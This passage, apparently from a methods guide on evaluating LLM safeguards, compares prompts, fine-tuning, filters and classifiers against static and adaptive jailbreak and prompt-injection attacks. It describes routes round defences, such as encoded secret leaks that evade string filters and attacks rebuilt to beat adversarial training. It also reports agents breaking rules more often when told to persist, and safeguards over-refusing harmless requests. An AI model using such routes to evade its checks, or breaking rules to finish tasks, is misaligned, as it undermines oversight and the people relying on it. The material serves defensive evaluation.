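| Base model | Untouched model | Control alone |
| Base model, tuned prompt | Prompt alone | Prompt and control |
| Fine-tuned model | Training alone | Training and control |
| Fine-tuned model, tuned prompt | Training and prompt | All three |

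*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) uses a smaller design of this kind. It compares a base model and a fine-tuned model, each with and without a separate safety classifier, and also includes models trained by DPO. It plots refusals of harmful and harmless requests side by side.

Testing the model without any safeguard shows how much there was to fix. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed external safeguards and tested them on a small Llama model. With no safeguard, 23.7% of attacks succeeded. When the classifier Llama Guard screened the prompts, 22.7% succeeded on average, so the filter reduced the success rate by only one percentage point. It let 70.4% of the attacks through, and the model refused most of those itself. Without the baseline, a reader could take the 22.7% figure to mean that the filter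 stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks.

The combined versions show whether two methods catch the same failures. Suppose the untouched assistant breaks the rule on 20% of tempting questions, naming Norvik in 18% and describing it without naming it in 2%. A string filter that replaces bad answers with a stock reply cuts the rate to 2%. A prompt alone might cut it to 4%, half of them names and half descriptions. Multiplying the two effects (20% × 0.1 × 0.2) predicts a combined rate of 0.4%, but the actual rate would be 2% because neither method stops the descriptions.

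### Equal effort for every method

Researchers spend longer on the method they are proposing than on the prompt they compare it with. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *AgentPolicyForge* to show how much difference this can make. They trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, as a guard that checks an agent's proposed tool calls against a written policy. They also tried three prompts on the same model without this training.

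| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single-shot prompt | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Untrained, decomposed prompt | 16.1% | 7.7% |
| Untrained, fused prompt | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Trained, fused prompt | 8.2% | 7.5% |

With the same prompt, training cut successful attacks by more than half but doubled the number of harmless tasks blocked. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that training improved both figures.

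A workable way to equalise effort is to give each method the same development data and the same budget of money and staff time, and to publish how many variants its builders tried. The work itself will differ, since a prompt needs drafts and fine-tuning needs examples.

The builders have to pick their best variant on the development set. Suppose they instead write 20 prompts, each with a true violation rate of 5%, and choose between them on a 200-question test set. By luck alone, the best-looking prompt will have a measured violation rate of about 2.4% on average. On a fresh test set, its rate would be about 5% again.

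### Counting the costs together

Training costs money once, while long prompts and output checks cost money on every answer. To compare them, the shop needs to estimate how many answers it will produce. A simple total is

total extra cost = F + N × (c + w × d)

where F is the one-time cost, N the number of answers, c the extra cost per answer, d the extra delay in seconds, and w what the shop thinks a second of a customer's time is worth. With invented figures and w at $0.002, the totals might be:

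| | One-time cost | Extra cost per answer | Extra delay | Total for 200,000 answers | Total for 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tuned prompt | $300 | $0.002 | 0.1 s | $740 | $4,700 |
| Fine-tuning | $1,500 | $0 | 0 s | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Output classifier | $600 | $0.001 | 0.5 s | $1,000 | $4,600 |

The prompt is the cheapest option at the lower volume and the most expensive at the higher one. The break-even point is the difference in one-time costs divided by the difference in cost per answer, a formula that *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) also uses. Here fine-tuning becomes cheaper than the prompt after 1,200 / 0.0022, or about 545,000 answers. If the rule changes every few months, or the provider retires the base model, the shop has to pay for fine-tuning again.

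Published break-even points can leave out the largest expense. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports that a small local model for reading radiology reports cost about $6 to build and saved $0.00224 per report compared with GPT-4o, so it would pay for itself after about 2,700 reports. The $6 covers labelling 2,000 reports and one training run, but not the experiment's other runs or any salaries. Adding $500 for a day of an engineer's time would move the break-even point to about 226,000 reports.

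A method must be accurate enough as well as cheap. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) considers a fine-tuned model worthwhile only once a test shows that its accuracy is within two points of that of the commercial service it would replace. In that study, reaching this level took at least 4,000 labelled examples, and with fewer, no saving made up for the lost accuracy.

The testers should report both the average delay and the delay that the slowest 5% of requests exceed, because an average can hide a few very long delays, especially if the shop regenerates rejected answers.

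### What to measure

Wang, Ji and colleagues group their measurements into security, efficiency and utility. Security covers the attack success rate and the share of attacks that the safeguard lets through. Efficiency covers the delay and GPU memory that the safeguard adds. They measure utility by the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly flags.

None of the 13 configurations tested was best at everything. GuardReasoner, a safeguard that reasons step by step before judging a prompt, had the lowest attack success rate, 13.5%, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory.

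Wang, Ji and colleagues also combined the five measurements into one score by rescaling each from 0 (worst configuration) to 1 (best) and averaging them. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier, came first. The version of GuardReasoner that checks answers came 11th, mostly because it scored zero on both delay and memory. If a hospital cared equally about security and utility and not at all about efficiency, the same figures would put that version of GuardReasoner first and Prompt Guard fourth. A single score is therefore useful only to readers who would weight the measurements the same way, so it is better to publish the measurements separately.

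The share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks doesn't show how many tasks get done. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six safeguards, one at a time, on the same simulated household robot. The strongest, RoboSafe, cut the share of attacks that ended in physical harm from 47.7% to 5.8%. It also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 64.8% to 11.3%.

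Blocking can also make a system look fast. With one of the other safeguards, the robot took 4% less time per task than with no safeguard, because blocked tasks end early. The delay on tasks the system finishes is what matters to users.

For agents, Yu and colleagues measure safe completion, the share of runs that finish the task without breaking the policy. In their simulated online shop, the gate slightly lowered ordinary task success, from 52.4% to 50.2%, but raised safe completion from 41.0% to 47.8%. The ordinary score counted runs that broke the policy as full successes. Most of the gain in safe completion depends on requiring a separate confirmation for each change. When one "yes" could cover several changes, safe completion was 47.1% without the gate.

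Fair comparisons also measure how often the agent acts. In the airline test, the gated agent made only a third as many changes to bookings, which by itself would reduce violations. But safe completion rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, so the gate didn't succeed merely by making the agent act less.

### Comparing at the same over-refusal rate

Methods often differ widely in how they trade off violations against over-refusal. In tests on one Mistral model, *HiRoute* (2026) reports over-refusal rates of 2.5%, 18.0% and 40.5% for three safety methods. The method with the lowest rate also had the best average safety score, so the ranking was clear. When the safer method also refuses more, safety scores alone can't show which is better.

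Most methods have a setting that moves them along this trade-off. A classifier has a threshold, a prompt can be more or less strict, and a developer can train several models with different penalties for moving away from the reference model. Testing each method at several settings gives a curve for each, so testers can compare the methods' violation rates at the same over-refusal rate, one the shop would accept.

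A method with only a few settings still gives a usable curve, because the shop can choose between two settings at random for each request. Suppose a classifier has these two settings:

| Setting | Violations | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8% | 1% |
| Strict | 2% | 5% |
| Each used half of the time | 5% | 3% |

A fine-tuned model with 4% violations and 3% over-refusal would beat the classifier at that over-refusal rate, even though it has twice as many violations as the classifier's strict setting. The random mixture only shows what the classifier could achieve at 3% over-refusal, and nobody has to deploy it.

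Shang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their systems at equal rates of wrongly blocked tasks, but they did make a partial check. The untrained guard often marked a violating call as needing verification without blocking it, so they rescored both guards, counting such marks as blocks. The trained guard still had fewer successful attacks and fewer wrongful blocks, which is better evidence for training than the original comparison.

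### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A method can do well on the kinds of task its developers had in mind and badly on others. Shang and colleagues tested their guard on 67 scenarios from groups it had not been trained on, and it did as well on these as on familiar ones. But the new scenarios came from the same collection and used the same ten kinds of policy, so this was a weak test of whether the guard works on other kinds of task.

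Results on outside material were less encouraging. On VIOLA, a separate collection of recorded runs by teams of agents, training cut successful attacks from 27.1% to 18.8%, but the trained guard blocked something in 12 of the 18 runs that followed the policy. In a third test, in which another model simulated the tools' replies, successful attacks fell from 20.0% to 2.2%, while wrongly blocked cases rose by about 13 percentage points. Much of the improvement outside the training collection could therefore have come from the guard blocking more often.

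The policy can also be unfamiliar. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models apply a policy given in the prompt. Nearly all of them did worse as the test moved from separate rules to exceptions and then to entirely new policy frameworks.

For the shop, unfamiliar requests might include questions in other languages, long conversations and products that it didn't sell when the testers wrote the development set. The testers should also time how long it takes to add a new rule with each method, such as one about a second rival's name.

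### When the filter and the scorer apply the same test

A filter will always score zero violations if the scorer applies the same test, as with Kim and colleagues' toxicity filter. If the shop's filter and scorer both searched for "Norvik", the score would be zero even if every customer received directions to the big boot shop by the station. Medical researchers call a related problem incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study helps determine the diagnosis used to judge it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) applies this concern to safeguards for AI agents.

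One much stronger claim for output filtering has this weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) concludes that output filtering was the only defence that held against a persistent attacker. The study is a collaboration between the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends Swept AI's products.

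An assistant's prompt contained three secrets, including an access token, and another model tried to extract them. The attacker could only send messages and read the replies. It sent ten messages per round and used the results to plan the next ten. Each reply received a leak score from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret and smaller amounts for the assistant's name or passages from the prompt.

In the long test, attacks on four prompt-based defences reached a score of at least 0.9 after 49 to 277 rounds. A filter on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds. Attacks on output filtering, alone or combined with all the other defences, scored zero for all 500 rounds. Deep and colleagues then ran both configurations three times, with 5,000 attacks in each run, and report no leaks "across all six runs and 15,000 total attacks". Six runs of 5,000 make 30,000, so 15,000 is presumably the total per configuration.

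The output filter blocks replies that contain strings from the prompt. The scorer checks replies for the secrets, the assistant's name, and any seven or more consecutive words from the prompt. If the filter blocks all of these, the leak score has to be zero. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret could pass the filter and then count as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scorer miss such leaks. The attacker also used the leak score to decide which attempts to develop, so its search did not favour attempts that produced disguised leaks.

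The most informative comparison removed the output filter and kept all the other defences. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 scored above zero and none scored above 0.10. Leaking one secret word for word scores 0.30, so no secret leaked that way even without the filter. The filter's measurable benefit here was stopping leaks of fragments such as the assistant's name.

Blocking those fragments may also block harmless replies. A filter that never lets the assistant's name through, for example, must block a reply in which the assistant introduces itself. The study did not measure this effect because it tested no harmless requests. It also had no fine-tuned version, and it stopped testing the weaker defences once they reached 0.9, so their leak rates come from campaigns of different lengths.

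The study gives good evidence that prompt-based defences can fail under sustained attack and that a string filter blocks the strings it is set to match, but it doesn't show that the filter kept the secrets safe. Deep and colleagues also advise developers to keep secrets out of prompts wherever possible. That advice doesn't depend on the scoring, because a model can't reveal a password it never receives.

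### Scoring that doesn't depend on the filter

The best remedy is to have people judge a sample of answers without knowing which method produced them. For the secret tokens in prompts, the judges could see only the assistant's replies and try to recover the token, which tests the harm directly, whatever form the leak takes.

Human judgement is slow, so most large tests also need an automatic judge that is separate from the filter. Yu and colleagues wrote a second set of rules by hand to score their gates, because scoring with the enforced rules "would be circular". They then audited the scorer by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 160 calls from runs with and without the gate. The model and the scorer agreed on only about half of the calls, roughly what chance would produce.

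Yu and colleagues investigated all 77 disagreements. The model had made factual mistakes in 30, 43 came from different readings of the policy, the scorer had missed a violation in three, and one stayed unresolved. The three misses mattered most, because when Yu and colleagues added two rules to the scorer to catch such cases, the violation rate with the gate in the simulated shop rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The original scorer had missed these violations because, like the gate, it had no rules for them.

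Separate rules can also contain the same error. The airline's policy lets customers with the cheapest tickets change cabin, but both the gate and the scorer treated this as forbidden. When Yu and colleagues compared the two sets of rules, the scorer agreed with all 228 of the gate's refusals in the airline test. Only the model's second opinion showed that some of those refusals were wrong.

An automatic judge needs to be tested against human labels on the kind of material it will judge. *MUSE* (2026) compared its judge, a GPT-5.2 model, with an unrelated classifier. The two agreed on 98.3% of single exchanges but only 62.1% of longer conversations. For agents, it is also useful to check the final state of files and accounts with code, because *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found cases where a model judged a run safe although a document had leaked.

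The testers should also audit the answers that the filter let through, since its log contains only the violations it caught. A random sample of the answers let through gives an unbiased estimate of how many violations remain. If violations are rare, a second judge can flag suspicious answers for closer reading, but reviewers still need to read some of the answers that both the filter and the judge considered harmless.

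### What zero failures can establish

A test with no failures can still set an upper limit on the failure rate, p. The chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 5,000 attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.06%, or one in 1,670. With 15,000 attempts and no failures, the limit is about 0.02%. A tester would need about 300 million attempts without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million.

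The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but the attacks in the Swept AI study were not. The attacker wrote many of them by revising earlier ones, so related attacks could fail for the same reason. If 5,000 related attacks carried as much information as 500 independent ones, the limit would be 0.6%. The most cautious approach is to count each campaign as one trial. Three campaigns without a leak are consistent with a success rate of up to 63% per campaign. That is probably too pessimistic, but it shows that repeated attempts from one starting point may establish little.

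The formula also applies only to failures that the scorer can detect. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen answers that passed the shop's filter and find no violations, the limit is 1%, so 100,000 such answers could still contain as many as 1,000 violations.

### Paired tests and the effect of persistence

Requests vary greatly in difficulty, so testers should give every version of the assistant the same requests. They can then compare the versions request by request, which often reveals a difference that the variation in difficulty would otherwise hide.

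In November 2026, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues) used this approach to study persistence, meaning instructions to keep working until a task is complete. It used 97 office scenarios in which an agent can't fully reach its goal without breaking a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment. Each scenario had two variants, giving 194 tasks for each of 12 open models. In the persistent condition, the agent was told to finish the job and got up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. The software made clear that the reminders didn't come from the user.

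When the user had stated the rule, the model Gemma 4 26B broke it in 33 tasks without persistence and 45 with it. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Broke the rule with persistence | Kept it with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule without persistence | 29 | 4 |
| Kept it without persistence | 16 | 145 |

An ordinary comparison of 33 out of 194 with 45 out of 194 gives a p-value of about 0.13, which most researchers would treat as inconclusive. The exact McNemar test considers only the 20 tasks where the outcome changed. If persistence made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 is

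2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four heads in 20 tosses. Analysing the same runs as pairs has turned an inconclusive result into fairly strong evidence.

Two variants of one scenario are not fully independent, so Lee and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios. For Gemma 4 26B, the increase of 6.2 percentage points had a 95% interval of 2.1 to 10.3.

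Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. Lee and colleagues compared 24 combinations of model and rule position, and 14 had p-values below 0.05. If persistence had no effect, chance alone would produce about one such result. The Holm correction, which *SOCpilot* (2026) uses in a study of responses to security incidents, sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. Ten of the 14 results remain significant after this correction, but the Gemma result does not. The overall effect of persistence is well supported, but the evidence for some individual models is weaker.

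| Average violation rate, 12 models | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Same rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

With persistence, 98.3% of document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. The averages also combine two very different groups of models. Without persistence, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six in at most 6.2%. All 12 were open models, and each ran each task only once per condition.

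These differences are large enough to decide a comparison between methods. A prompt could look much safer when tested without persistence instructions than in an agent told never to stop early. Prompting could also look poor if the tester leaves the rule in a document, so a fair test puts it in the instructions. All eight versions of the assistant should run with the same persistence instructions that the finished product will use.

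Lee and colleagues included a control for excessive caution, in which the same action was allowed. The models took it in 64% to 94% of runs. gpt-oss-20b had the lowest rate, but it often used none of the work tools, so some of its apparent obedience was a failure to do the job. The control was run only without persistence, so the study can't show how many more legitimate tasks the models would have completed with persistence, to weigh against the extra violations. Persistence also required more computing. The models read a median of 934,000 tokens per run with it, compared with 255,000 without.

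## Tests against attackers who adapt to the defence

A fair comparison gives every version of the shop's assistant the same requests, but an attacker will look for the requests that a particular version handles worst. In a static attack, testers use prompts written without knowledge of the defence, usually from a public collection. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompts in response to the defence.

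### Why static attacks overrate a defence

A defence's success against one list of prompts gives only an upper limit on its strength, because an attacker may find a prompt that isn't on the list. The lists also tend to be easy to defend against. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports that nearly all public collections consist of attacks on undefended models. The people who wrote those attacks therefore never had to get past the defence under test.

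*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a defence's measured success can depend on the attacks used to test it. One of the seven safeguards tested was a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter blocked all 100 harmful prompts that carried a machine-generated string, the kind of attack such filters were designed to stop. It blocked none of 100 harmful prompts that an automated search had optimised while keeping them fluent.

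*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers defences against hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. With Qwen3-4B, the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The choice of cases may explain part of the difference, because the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive one from 40 that the researchers selected as vulnerable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

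### What a threat model must state

A threat model describes the attacker that a test assumes. It has to state the attacker's knowledge, access, number of attempts, feedback and goal, because changing any of these can change the result. The table compares three studies: the 2024 test in which Kim and colleagues banned the word "purple"; *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024); and the study by Bayoumi and colleagues.

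| | One forbidden word | Help with making a bomb | Layered defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The whole design | The prompts of the model and the classifiers | Only what the replies reveal |
| Access | The model's weights | Token probabilities from every component, but no weights | Text replies |
| Attempts | No stated limit | Up to $2,000 of queries | Ten per forbidden behaviour |
| Feedback | Everything the model computes | Token probabilities and replies | The reply and whether it succeeded |
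| Goal | An answer that contains the word | Usable instructions that the attacker didn't supply | An answer that carries out one of 300 harmful behaviours |

Security researchers call these levels of access white-box, grey-box and black-box. Assuming too much access is safer than assuming too little, since a defence that withstands a grey-box attacker will probably also withstand someone with an ordinary account. However, a white-box test of an output filter must not let the attacker switch the filter off.

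The goals in the first two columns conflict. Wang and colleagues don't count it as a success when an attack makes a model repeat what the attacker already knew or produce a string the attacker chose in advance, because a far less capable model could fail in the same way. By that standard, making a model say "purple" would never count. The standard seems right for a rule about weapons, since the attacker learns nothing. It would be wrong for the shop's Norvik rule, because the owner doesn't want the name to appear at all, even if the customer typed it first.

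### A single forbidden word

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions likely to bring up the word "purple", and kept 285 of them for testing. Without a defence, three open models with about seven billion parameters each avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with DPO, and afterwards added further defences to them one at a time.

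| Defence | Word avoided on ordinary questions | Under an optimised attack | Under an attack rebuilt for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 100% | at most 3.5% | – |
| With adversarial training | 99–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
| With the input paraphrased first | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10–38% |
| With example refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| With a filter for improbable text | 100% | 100% | 0–24% |

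Adversarial training means further training on examples that include attacks. Kim and colleagues trained models on ten optimised attacks and tested them on ten new ones, all of which the models resisted. But they had built both sets against the models before this training. When they rebuilt the attacks against the trained models, the defence's success rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. Testing only on the first set of unseen attacks would therefore have made the defence look completely successful.

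Training did make attacks harder. On one model, the search took 100 steps against the original version, about 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after adversarial training. Another model resisted the first rebuilt attack and failed only after Kim and colleagues gave the attacker more control over the input format, which a hosted service might not allow. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

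This experiment is unnecessary for an exact output filter, which blocks the word whatever the prompt. Unlike in the test with secret tokens, the rule here bans only the exact string that the filter checks for, so an attacker cannot break the rule without the filter catching it.

### A forbidden behaviour that needs judgement

Wang and colleagues chose the rule that the model must not help anyone make a lethal bomb. The rule is narrow, but no word filter can enforce it. People judged whether each attack had worked. An answer counted as a violation only if it contained correct and specific technical information that wasn't in the prompt, and if the prompt and answer together were complete enough for a schoolchild to build a deadly device.

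The researchers rejected automatic grading because a developer could reuse the grader as a filter. Human grading has weaknesses too. The graders were the paper's authors, who knew what they were testing, though at least two had to agree on borderline cases. They couldn't read every answer, so software often selected the most suspicious ones, which makes some of the success rates lower bounds. In one class of attack, their own new classifier helped identify successful attacks on the other classifiers, so an answer that both classifiers missed could have gone unnoticed.

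A trained model failed a test if even one attack succeeded. For classifiers, which can block anything if the threshold is low enough, Wang and colleagues used over-refusal instead:

τ = the lowest harm score given to any successful attack

over-refusal = the share of harmless requests that score τ or higher

The classifier failed if the threshold needed to block every successful attack pushed over-refusal above 5%. Suppose three attacks get harmful answers, which the classifier scores at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Blocking all three requires a threshold of 0.3. If 8% of harmless requests also score at least 0.3, the classifier fails. This criterion is generous to the classifier because it sets the threshold after the attacks are known, while an operator has to choose one beforehand. The criterion also makes the two halves of the next table hard to compare.

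| Defence and measure | Fixed collection | Automated rewriting | Hand-written | Aimed at the classifier | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safety-trained models, attack success | 0–6.5% | 0–2.1% | 20–100% | – | 0–100% |
| Three adversarially trained models, attack success | 0% | 0% | 10–60% | – | 0–97% |
| Five existing classifiers, over-refusal | 0% | 0–6.5% | 0.2–96% | 31–100% | 23–100% |
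| New classifier, over-refusal | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every model and every classifier failed at least one test, although adversarial training and all five existing classifiers looked perfect on the fixed collection. The most capable of the five, a prompted GPT-4o, did very well in the first three tests but failed completely against text written to mislead the classifier itself, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well will also follow an attacker's instructions.

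The new classifier had the opposite result. Wang and colleagues improved it after people found six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and it then withstood all four of the other classes of attack. But one of the 321 old attacks in the fixed collection beat it consistently. Because the classifier has no adjustable threshold, it could stop that attack only by refusing everything, so its over-refusal is 100%. That score is harsh for one miss in 321, but an attacker who knows which attack works can keep using it. Static collections take few resources to run, and this one exposed a weakness that the adaptive attacks had not.

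### How far the older models limit these results

Kim and colleagues used small models from 2023, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against a model released in late 2026. Computer Weekly reported that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models but several hours in later ones, although every system they tested had some weakness. The public and expert attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also took far more effort than any attack in the Kim and Wang studies.

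Neither study shows that current training would fail as badly. But both show how tests can mislead, and that problem depends less on the model's age. One defence scored 100% on new attacks and almost 0% on attacks rebuilt to beat it. The exact filter's result doesn't depend on the model at all.

### Ten attempts against a layered defence

Bayoumi and colleagues published newer evidence in November 2026, although their two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, are small and date from 2024. They compared using no defence with two ways of strengthening the prompt. A self-reminder adds a safety note after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data the model should not obey. Their layered defence uses both, then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and replaces the answer if it looks harmful.

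The adaptive attacker was another language model, which had ten attempts to elicit each of 300 harmful behaviours. The over-refusal rate is based on 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, so it is higher than it would be in ordinary use.

| | Qwen, static attacks | Qwen, ten attempts | Qwen, over-refusal | Llama, static attacks | Llama, ten attempts | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
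| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Llama, the static test doesn't distinguish the self-reminder from spotlighting, but when attackers get ten attempts, they beat spotlighting about twice as often. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that static tests can lead a developer to the wrong defence. That is fair on security, but the self-reminder also refused nine percentage points more of the harmless prompts, so some developers might still prefer spotlighting. The layered defence had the lowest attack success on both models, though its lead over the self-reminder on Llama is small enough to be due to chance.

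Most of the adaptive attacker's gain came from repeated attempts. Of 100 behaviours, static attacks succeeded against the layered Qwen system on 11, and the adaptive attacker succeeded on 48. An attacker that knew only that each attempt had failed, without seeing the replies, still succeeded on 41. Making refusals less informative would therefore help little. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 69 behaviours. Both attackers succeeded on fewer, so some behaviours were much harder to obtain than others.

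The design probably exaggerates the rise, because an automatic classifier decided when an attack had succeeded and the attacker stopped at the first success. If the classifier wrongly called 2% of harmless replies harmful, a static test with one attempt per behaviour would have a 2% chance of recording a false success, while ten attempts would have an 18% chance of recording at least one. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that their comparisons are unaffected because they used the same classifier throughout. This is reasonable for comparing defences, but not for comparing one attempt with ten.

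The study also gives some idea of what each layer contributes. In the static test on Qwen, the input layers alone allowed 18.3% of attacks, barely better than spotlighting, and adding the output check cut this to 9.7%. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An output check alone might offer a better trade-off between blocking attacks and avoiding wrongful refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test one.

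An earlier attempt to reduce over-refusal applied the defence only to prompts that a classifier considered risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage cascade has the same weakness.

### Giving every method an equally strong attacker

Sending the same attacks to every method isn't fair, because each method has a different weak point.

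| Method | Where an attacker will look |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Text that competes with the instruction |
| Training | Inputs unlike the training examples |
| Exact filter or mask | The forbidden meaning in a form the rule allows |
| Output classifier | Harmful answers that score low |
| Action gate | Errors in its records, and routes to the tools that avoid it |

Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that beat the defended Qwen model and replayed each one once on Llama with the same defence. Only 7% worked. If they had developed every attack on Qwen, Llama would have looked almost invulnerable. In a fair test, the attacker should have the same goals, the same budget and equal information about the defence for each system, but be free to spend the budget differently on each one.

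Counting attempts is a poor way to equalise the budget when attempts differ in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead, using the standard estimate

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For a model with seven billion parameters, a 250-token reply takes about 3.5 trillion operations. One step of a gradient-based search, which uses the model's internals, takes the equivalent of about 131 passes over some 100 tokens, or 183 trillion operations. Ten steps therefore take about 50 times as much computation as generating replies to ten ready-made templates.

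Whether safety training seems to help can depend on the attack used to test it. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning.

| Attack success within ten attempts | Original | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |
| Automated rewriting | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient-based search | 36% | 67% |

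A tester who used only rewriting would report a large improvement, while one who used only gradient-based search would report serious harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the extra training covered attacks in natural language, and gradient-based search produces strings that look nothing like natural language. They didn't adapt any of the attacks to a particular defence, so each class may include stronger attacks.

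Computing power also doesn't measure an attacker's skill. For human attackers, the hours they spend and the prize money offered are better measures. A simpler figure for readers is the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes estimating this number from smaller tests.

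Each method should be tested against several classes of attack, and the attacker should count as successful if any of them works. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a guard model, which is a classifier that checks both prompts and answers, let through 3% of attacks from a long automated search. It let through 19% of attacks that a language model wrote and revised, even though these used a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. A prompt that encourages the model to refuse let through 75% of the search attacks and 7% of the model-written ones, so the two tests rank the defences in opposite orders. The study's published counts imply that at least one of the two attacks succeeded in about 21% of cases against the guard model and 76% against the prompt. The guard model is clearly the stronger defence, but it is much weaker than its 3% result on the automated search suggests.

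### Attacking the combined system

Developers often justify layers by multiplying their failure rates. If two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Multiplying is correct only if ρ is zero.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of checks on 560 agent actions that a gate should have blocked. A set of coded rules missed 13.4% of them and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, rather than the expected 1.1%, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Adding more rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

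These actions came from fixed collections, and Yang warns that the near-independence may not hold against an attacker who adapts. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. If the judge still missed its usual share, the combined miss rate would rise from 1.3% to 10.5%, even before the attacker tried to fool the judge.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a layered defence as a whole. For six layers without the guard model, they first predicted the attack success rate by counting the harmful behaviours on which separate attacks had beaten every layer. They predicted 47%, but an attack on the whole system succeeded on 57%. The best single layer allowed 65%, so combining the layers lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18.

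Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between layers, but chance probably explains part of it. An automated search fails on some behaviours by bad luck, and requiring every separate search to succeed counts those failures as protection. The prediction was also too low, at 65% compared with 72%, for a pair of layers that had blocked none of the fluent attacks in a separate test.

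Over-refusal was even harder to predict from tests of the individual layers. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 drew a refusal from at least one of the seven layers when each was tested separately. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself. Some layers change the prompt or the way the model answers, so later layers receive different input than in their own tests.

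The guard model alone had an attack success rate of 3% and refused 26 of the harmless prompts. With the other six layers added, the attack success rate was 2%, a difference well within chance, but the system refused more than three times as many harmless prompts. A developer who looked only at attack success would miss the increase in refusals.

### The UK institute's principles

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, turns much of this into a procedure for developers of frontier models:

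1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards in the planned system.
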